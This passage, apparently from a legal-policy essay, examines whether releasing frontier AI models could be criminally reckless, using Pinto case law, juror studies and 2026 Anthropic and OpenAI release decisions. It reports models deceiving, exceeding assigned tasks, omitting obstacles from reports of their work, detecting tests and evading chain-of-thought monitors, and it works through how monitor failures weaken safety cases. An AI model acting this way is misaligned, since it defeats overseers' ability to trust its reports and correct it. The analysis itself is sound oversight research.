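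Epstein also relied on industry practice. Over 90% of standard American cars had their fuel tanks in the same position as the Pinto's, and he thought this and Ford's compliance with federal standards should settle a criminal case in its favour. The California court treated industry custom as irrelevant to whether a product is defective. So an AI developer whose safeguards match its competitors' would have a stronger defence against a charge of recklessness than against a product defect claim.

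### How jurors react to a risk analysis

If juries applied the Hand formula, a company with a sound risk analysis would be safer in court than one that had never thought about the danger. In experiments, the opposite tends to happen. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident. The accounts varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Some participants read about a sound analysis, which should in theory have cleared the company even of negligence. It did not make punitive damages less likely, and overall the analyses made them more frequent. Companies that put a higher value on life, as government agencies do, received larger penalties. Participants seem to have used that value as an anchor, or starting point, for the damages they awarded.

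Some real verdicts look similar. After a six-year-old died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with one dead child, when they should compare the total cost across all vehicles with the number of deaths the part would prevent.

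There are reasons to be cautious about the experiments. Viscusi repeated the basic finding in *Punitive Damages*, but there the size of the award varied with how the company presented its analysis. He and four colleagues also published a book based on about twenty experiments with mock jurors. Exxon, which was fighting a large punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for part of that research, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on it for that reason. Vidmar disputed the book's case for reform. Someone reading a short scenario alone also doesn't hear witnesses or argue with other jurors, although Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reports that deliberation made the awards in these experiments larger and more variable. And the main scenarios were about cars, which jurors drive themselves, so we can only guess whether they would treat an AI company the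 same way.

If the finding holds, it gives companies a reason to avoid analysing risks. Viscusi partly blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* proposes a safe harbour for companies that make responsible risk decisions using the value of a statistical life. That would stop companies from choosing a conveniently low price for a life, but they would still estimate the probabilities themselves. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so they have less freedom to keep quiet about risk. But their lawyers might well advise them not to write down how many deaths they think a release could cause.

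### Hindsight

Jurors also judge a risk after learning what happened. In a 1995 experiment by Sam Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against river flooding. One group took part in an imaginary hearing before any flood, and only 24% thought the danger justified the precaution. Another group read similar evidence in an imaginary trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group received instructions meant to counteract hindsight that made no significant difference.

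Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* rejects the argument that hindsight bias makes juries unfit to set punitive damages. Judges may still be better at the task. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than potential jurors did. The jurors made especially large errors about unlikely accidents with very large losses, a category that includes the worst dangers of frontier models.

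It is reasonable to raise a risk estimate somewhat after a disaster, because the disaster is evidence that the risk was higher than people thought. Take again the company that estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, with a 1% chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10. If the disaster happens, the probability that the analysis was wrong rises from 1% to about 91%, so the jury would be right to suspect a mistake. But recklessness depends on what the company knew at the time, and a mistake it had no reason to suspect would not make it reckless. Its best protection would be a dated record of how it reached its estimate, but that record might also show the company weighing lives against costs, which jurors dislike.

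### Which benefits count

The *Barker* factors include the cost of a safer design but not the manufacturer's profit itself, and the *Grimshaw* court clearly thought it wrong to balance lives against corporate profits. It makes more sense to consider how cost affects buyers. Ford wanted to sell the Pinto for no more than $2,000, and adding $15.30 would have raised that price by less than 1%. A precaution that doubled the price would have been harder to justify, because many people would have had to keep driving older and perhaps more dangerous cars.

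Benefits to strangers can count too. The hospital in Robinson's example will treat people who have no connection to the builder. Under the ALI's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of civil law, the relevant factors include the social value of the interest that the conduct advances, how likely the conduct is to advance it, and whether a less dangerous course would do as well. So speculative benefits count, but a one-in-ten chance of a cure counts for much less than a certain cure.

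The last of these questions would probably cause AI companies the most trouble. The jury in the California case had to judge Ford for selling the Pinto without some inexpensive parts. No jury in the Pinto cases had to decide whether the world was better off with cheap small cars. Similarly, a developer would have to show what the people who benefit from its model would have lost if it had tested for longer or added another safeguard. It could not justify a release just by adding up everything the model does for users and for medicine.

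Suppose a model will save 1,000 lives a year through medical research, and three more months of testing would halve a 1 in 100 chance that it causes 100,000 deaths. In expectation, the delay loses 250 lives and saves 500, so releasing the model immediately is hard to justify. If the initial chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the testing saves 5 expected lives and the delay does more harm than good. This is true even if the medical benefits have only a 1 in 10 chance of arriving, because the delay still loses 25 expected lives. Large benefits can therefore justify an early release, but only if the danger is small enough. The company that wants to release the model will usually have produced the estimates of both the benefits and the danger.

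### Risks to people who never agreed

The surgeon's patient normally consents to the operation and is the person it might save, whereas Richard Grimshaw was a child in somebody else's car. Even the people who bought Pintos knew nothing about the crash tests, so they had hardly agreed to the danger. Viscusi argues that well-informed buyers' choices lead manufacturers to an efficient level of safety, but he accepts that the market doesn't price some risks, such as environmental hazards. The victims of a biological attack would be in a similar position to the neighbours of a polluting factory, because they might never have used the model that helped the attacker.

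A risk of death isn't unjustifiable merely because the people exposed to it haven't consented. Robinson points out that anyone who builds a factory, drives to the theatre or opens an umbrella creates some risk for others. If everyone at risk had to consent, a single objector could stop almost anything.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested a better test, which is whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers endanger each other to roughly the same extent, and each of them gets to drive. A pilot who crashes into a house has exposed the people inside to a risk they did not impose on him. Fletcher thought that victims of such one-sided risks should generally receive compensation, even if the flight was worthwhile. Releasing a frontier model is more like flying the plane, because a few companies endanger everybody and most people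 create no comparable danger in return. However, strangers may also share in the benefits, which makes the arrangement less one-sided, as opponents of strict liability tend to stress.

Fletcher's argument is mainly about who should pay for the harm, and a worthwhile flight does not become reckless just because the risk it imposes is one-sided. But his argument is a good reason to give less weight to the gains of a company and its customers when other people bear most of the danger. The Code's definition of recklessness doesn't mention consent, so a jury would have to consider consent as part of the nature and purpose of the conduct. A prosecutor would surely point out that the people who died did not stand to gain.

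## Anthropic's Claude Mythos: restricted access and a rating of low risk

AI companies can choose who uses a model because they often keep it on their own computers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. By November it was selling a stronger successor to the public, with safeguards against misuse. It rated the risk that this successor would itself do something disastrous as low.

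### Who could use each version

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that, by the day of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It matters a great deal who learns of such vulnerabilities first, because defenders can repair them and attackers can use them to break in.

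Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon Web Services, to give the software industry time to prepare before other models caught up. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) without selling the model. One of the *Restatement* factors is whether a less dangerous course would serve the same purpose. The restriction fits this factor because a small group of defenders could repair widely used software without Anthropic giving everyone else the same tool.

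The head start lasted only nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a few defenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but a weaker model answered when Fable users asked about certain dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both three days after the launch because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic released updated versions in September and November.

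| Version | Who could use it | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Project Glasswing partners | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Fable 5 (June) | The general public, with safeguards | Very low |
| Mythos 5 (June) | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | Very low |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | All users, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology | Low |
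| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Organisations that Anthropic approves for security or biomedical work | Low |

Misalignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and causes serious harm. The ratings in the table don't cover the risk that people misuse the model, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that these are also a single model with different safeguards. Restricting Mythos therefore protects the public only as well as Fable's safeguards work. Someone who defeated those safeguards would have much of what the approved organisations have, so a court could not assess the November release as if only vetted defenders had the model.

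### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are |
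| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need, for weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk |
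| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, and logs of all critical development work that AI systems check for problems |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so its most cautious release decision, on Mythos Preview, doesn't correspond to any of them. The company addresses statutory definitions, such as those in SB 53, in separate compliance documents. A jury deciding whether a release was a gross deviation would need to consider everything the company knew, including dangers for which it had set no threshold.

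The industry-wide recommendations are stricter than Anthropic's own plans. They mostly call for a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, similar to the safety cases OpenAI has adopted. But Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if its competitors don't.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the risk left after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

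Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other models. In court, such an acknowledgement would almost amount to conceding that the risk was substantial and that the company knew it. The defence would then have to show that the release was justified, or at least not a gross deviation. Anthropic shares the full reports with at least 200 employees, so a prosecutor would have many possible witnesses to what the company believed.

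Outside checks are weaker than internal ones. Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

### The promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy promised more. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That month it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

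In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in Version 3.0. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, Anthropic said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Futurism linked the change to the lack of any strong law binding Anthropic's competitors.

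Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its main competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which seems the most likely case. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this adds no commitment to do so.

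Critics have fairly objected that collecting and publishing information about a risk doesn't prevent a company from taking it. Anthropic could publish a candid Risk Report, miss the goals in its safety roadmap (which it says are not hard commitments) and release the model anyway. The policy change also removed a standard that a court could have used, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken the company's commitment under the old policy.

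A court could read the argument about competitors in two ways. If it means somebody else would have created the danger anyway, it is a poor defence, just as a street racer can't excuse himself by saying the other driver would have raced someone else. If it means the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, it is a claim about benefits, which a jury could weigh. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that when job candidates tell competitors they chose Anthropic for its safety practices, the competitors copy those practices. This is plausible but hard to measure, and Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in believing it.

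Both promises depend on the automated-research threshold, so it matters who decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's then-recent estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

These figures don't settle the dispute, because the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress compared with the past. AI could make researchers twice as fast while other sources of progress declined, and in July Anthropic revised the threshold to make clear that this would not count. The revision is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration. But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build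 the next generation. That need not mean twice as fast, but Anthropic would have to explain the difference to a jury.

### The evidence for "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its previous models. Anthropic also called the model its best-aligned so far and the one likely to pose the greatest misalignment risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it does so rarely.

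The June system card gave the risk rating as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" sixteen days after the launch (Anthropic, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", explaining that incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about the risk.

Anthropic kept the risk rating at low for Mythos 5.2. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the new model did at least as well as its recent models on most measures of alignment.

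Mythos 5 therefore had the better rating, although its successor seems to have behaved at least as well in most tests. The ratings and test results may be consistent, because a rating also depends on what a model could do if it misbehaved and how far the company trusts its own tests. But nobody could work out the rating from the test results. Nor could anyone use them to calculate the probability of a disaster, which would also depend on how often situations that prompt misbehavior arise in real work and whether anyone would notice in time.

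Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the low rating. He complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, though he thought this usually led to good decisions. He also agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons. In the relevant exercise, no team using the model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. If a company doesn't decide this beforehand, it can keep explaining away higher scores until the evidence is overwhelming.

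The good behaviour in tests may also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be under test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases, it misbehaves in only about 3.5% of them overall, which looks reassuring.

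There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves that differently in tests and in ordinary work. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a model that also suspects tests during ordinary work might behave well there too. Still, the finding makes good test results less reassuring, and Anthropic had been less certain about the risk since September. As in David Treiman's example, a company that knows it can't measure a risk well would struggle to argue that it was aware only of a low risk.

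### Does "low" answer the legal question?

A low risk can still be substantial. The Colorado Supreme Court called the risk that Nathan Hall would kill someone "probably slight" and still sent him to trial. Anthropic has far worse harm in mind than one death, since it uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

With harms on this scale, the result depends almost entirely on how a court interprets "substantial". If the minimum is fixed at 5%, a low risk would presumably not qualify and the prosecution would fail. But if the minimum is 1% for one death and falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in 10 billion for a hundred million deaths. No test could show that a model's risk is smaller than that. Every frontier release might then count as a substantial risk, and the case would depend on whether the release was justified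 and how far the company had departed from what a law-abiding developer would do.

If Anthropic stated a probability, at least the second of these readings would be usable. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 100,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000. For a disaster that kills a million people, the change in Anthropic's rating would raise the expected deaths from 10 to 1,000. If both terms meant something close to 1 in 1,000, the change would hardly matter. Anthropic hasn't published the ranges, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Readers of the June system card also had no way to notice that the summary contained the wrong word.

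A rough range with an explanation of its weaknesses would be more informative than "low", although there are decent reasons for avoiding a number, because any estimate would be weak and jurors dislike companies that put figures on deaths. A range would show whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, and it would give Anthropic something definite to weigh against the benefits it is meant to consider under its policy.

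### The training delay as evidence of care and awareness

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier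 models.

This is good evidence of care. In *People v. Reagan*, the employer escaped a charge of reckless endangerment because it had tried to avert the danger, and Anthropic has a longer record of such efforts. In April it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had since moved about 150 product engineers to security work, cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, and built a system to block models that try to escape their tests.

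The same record is also evidence that Anthropic was aware of the risks. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had revealed very real cybersecurity risks, including possible disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure. In September, he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also called building AI too fast "reckless". Lawyers suing a developer would certainly quote that word, although he was not using it in its legal sense.

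The delay itself could be used in the same way. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the next models require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove fault. They don't cover earlier improvements, so a jury could hear about this delay if the next model caused a disaster in 2027.

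Amodei was writing about future models, and a standard too low for them may be adequate for Mythos 5.2. But the existing models stayed on sale. If one of them caused serious harm in December, the claimant would ask why safeguards that were inadequate for a new release were adequate for the old one. Anthropic could answer that the older model was less capable, but this would be convincing only if the harm needed capabilities the older model lacked.

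Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial amount of caution, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

The Hand formula takes into account the cost of the delay, which may have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation eleven days before the announcement, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but a company whose investors welcome a delay would struggle to argue that it could not afford a somewhat longer one.

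In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of disaster from building AI depends largely on developers' choices rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is probably true, and it is a good argument for safety work. It would also help a prosecutor, because the more control a company has over a risk, the harder it is to justify omitting a practical safeguard.

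If a competitor took the same precautions but published nothing, a prosecutor would have fewer statements to quote as evidence that it was aware of the risk. A jury could still infer that awareness from the expertise of the competitor's staff, as in *Hall*.

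## OpenAI's Astra models: one release shelved, the next approved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI cancelled a launch that was weeks away, whereas Anthropic had delayed a model it had not yet begun to train.

### What OpenAI found in each model

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human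 help. Both faults are more dangerous in such a model because nobody checks each step.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale only in early September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the company's most aligned model. In one test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. So a good result for one model did little to predict how the next would behave. OpenAI does not seem to have published GPT-6.1's scores, or the scores it needed to pass.

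More is public about GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's main findings. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses after finding that users could trick it more easily.

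These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI had just shelved. GPT-6.2 is probably less deceptive than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 partly for deception and rated GPT-6.2 roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, which it considered acceptable. But this assumes that OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, which a court would want to check.

In practice, OpenAI may have required a new model to behave about as well as the last one on sale. This standard is weak if each release can be slightly worse. A model 5% more deceptive than its predecessor might pass, but ten such releases would raise the rate of deception by 63%. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already fairly misaligned. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to get harder, so he concluded from similar scores that OpenAI was falling behind.

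### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three dangers. The public text, Version 2, dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used its categories and levels to rate GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Tracked danger | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningfully helps people with basic training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | High |
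| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | High |

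OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A jury could find a risk substantial even if nobody could measure it.

Deception is not in the table, so GPT-6.1 could have had the same ratings as GPT-6.2 and still been unfit to release. The framework covers deception indirectly, through a rule for models that reach High or Critical for any tracked danger. If OpenAI finds that such a model tends to undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving people, the argument for its safety has to hold despite that tendency. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 under this rule. It might also have relied on a newer requirement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced in August that the company would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout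 training.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI can release it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" suggests that a larger risk is acceptable, and Version 2 does not specify how much larger.

Version 2 also defines severe harm very narrowly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at 50 deaths. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count under that framework but not under Version 2, though a court would hardly treat 500 deaths as minor.

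The framework is stricter than criminal law in one respect. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, it is meant to consider the model's capabilities, the associated risks, how well the safeguards work and the risk from other companies' models. The list omits the benefits of the release. So on paper, OpenAI can't justify weaker safeguards by arguing that a model would be unusually useful, whereas a jury could take that usefulness into account.

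The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The framework requires records of the group's reasoning, so a warning that OpenAI's leadership rejected would be extremely damaging in a later trial. It might also matter who did the underlying work. Constantin (2026) describes a dispute about this in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

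For each of the three dangers, Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

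OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, citing much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. These were serious and expensive precautions, but a claimant could ask whether OpenAI had defined a Critical standard before it continued developing the model, or had assembled the best safeguards it could and then judged them good enough.

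### When a competitor releases a model without safeguards

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

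The clause is probably still in force. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but it doesn't seem to have replaced the April 2025 text. There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause for either Astra model, and it could not properly have done so in secret.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and the clause's conditions don't apply to that assessment. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce anything publicly.

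As a legal excuse, the clause would most help OpenAI argue that the risk was small. If an attacker could get the same assistance from a competitor's model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add little danger. A claimant might also struggle to prove that the weaker safeguards caused a particular attack. If OpenAI was more careful than other developers, a prosecutor would find it harder to show a gross deviation.

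OpenAI would need a good reason to weaken safeguards that already worked, and losing customers to a less careful competitor is not a very good one. If Ford had fitted the $2.35 shield to every Pinto, then removed it because another company's cars didn't have one, it could no longer have said that the shield was untested or impractical. OpenAI would be in the same position, and its public announcement would help to show that it had acted deliberately.

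The conditions also allow more than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 25% and still be more protective than the competitor, but it would let through 75 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and the same increase looks smaller when the existing danger is large. If the competitor has already created a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, adding another 1 in 1,000 raises the risk by only a tenth. That is still 10 more expected deaths, which the competitor's conduct does not justify.

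### Safety cases and staged reviews

On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI wanted structured safety documents to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

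OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a review before the model moves from one to the next. During research, frontier models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the protections must handle misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale. The middle stage matters even for a model that is never released, because a deceptive model can do damage inside the company.

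A threshold test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but a safety case also has to explain why that ability won't lead to disaster, and each step in the explanation can be wrong. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in 1 in 10,000 tasks, monitors miss 1 in 100 attempts, and security fails to contain 1 in 100 of the missed attempts. If the failures are independent, a harmful attempt succeeds on average once in 100 million tasks.

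But a model that is good at hiding its intentions may also be good at finding security flaws. If the monitors miss half of its attempts and the security fails to stop one in ten of the attempts they miss, the figure becomes 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times worse. The model could have the same capability rating in both cases.

The findings on GPT-6.2 matter to this kind of argument because, as with Mythos 5.2, signs that the model knows it is being tested make any estimate of how often it attempts harm less reliable. If it has become better at evading monitors, they may also miss more attempts. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for models that can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of their chain of thought, but doing better in some tests doesn't show that a model can do this reliably. Mowshowitz accepted that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage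 or escape when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. A good safety case would specify how much less effective the monitors could become before the argument failed.

Safety cases have their own weakness, because a determined company can nearly always write one. A company can at least fail a threshold that it set in advance, but a safety case needs a reviewer who is able and willing to reject it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before the GPT-6.2 system card, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company. This should help, although outside assessors are only a partial check if OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision.

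The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk to include the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions might be the most useful part of the document for a court. Suppose OpenAI writes that a release is acceptable as long as monitors catch 95% of test attacks, and three months later they catch only 70%. If OpenAI knows this and keeps selling the model unchanged, it can't easily say that it was unaware of the danger.

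### Using a refusal as evidence

If accused of recklessness, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it had no practical alternative to releasing a model, because it shelved GPT-6.1 and had a successor on sale within about two months. Its customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost, so customers did lose something by waiting. But it would be hard to argue that getting these improvements a few weeks earlier justified a serious risk of mass death.

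If GPT-6.2 caused a disaster, the claimant's lawyers would demand the test results for both models. They would have a strong case if GPT-6.2 had done as badly as GPT-6.1 on the faults that OpenAI found unacceptable in September. If GPT-6.2 had done clearly better, OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had enforced its standard when it shelved GPT-6.1, even though doing so was expensive.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 does not prove that releasing it would have been reckless. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want one that lies about its work or uses their apps without permission. It may also have set a higher standard than the law requires. If courts made each company's voluntary standards legally binding on it, a cautious developer would face stricter law than a careless one. Like the penalties for risk analysis in Viscusi's experiments,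 this would give companies a reason to stop setting standards, or at least to stop writing them down.

A fairer approach would treat the shelving as evidence of what any frontier developer can do. A competitor that released a similarly deceptive model would then have to explain why it hadn't tested for deception, or why it released the model despite finding it. OpenAI would get credit for shelving the earlier model, but would still have to defend GPT-6.2 using evidence about that model.

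Companies would also have less to gain from staying silent if missing records led to penalties. Two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model. If a regulator upheld such a complaint, it could penalise the company for the missing assessments without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

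## Meta's release framework: counting benefits and comparing with existing tools

Meta considers the benefits of a release from the start, while OpenAI's list of factors for judging its safeguards omits them. Meta has let outsiders download the weights of many of its models, and it can't undo those releases.

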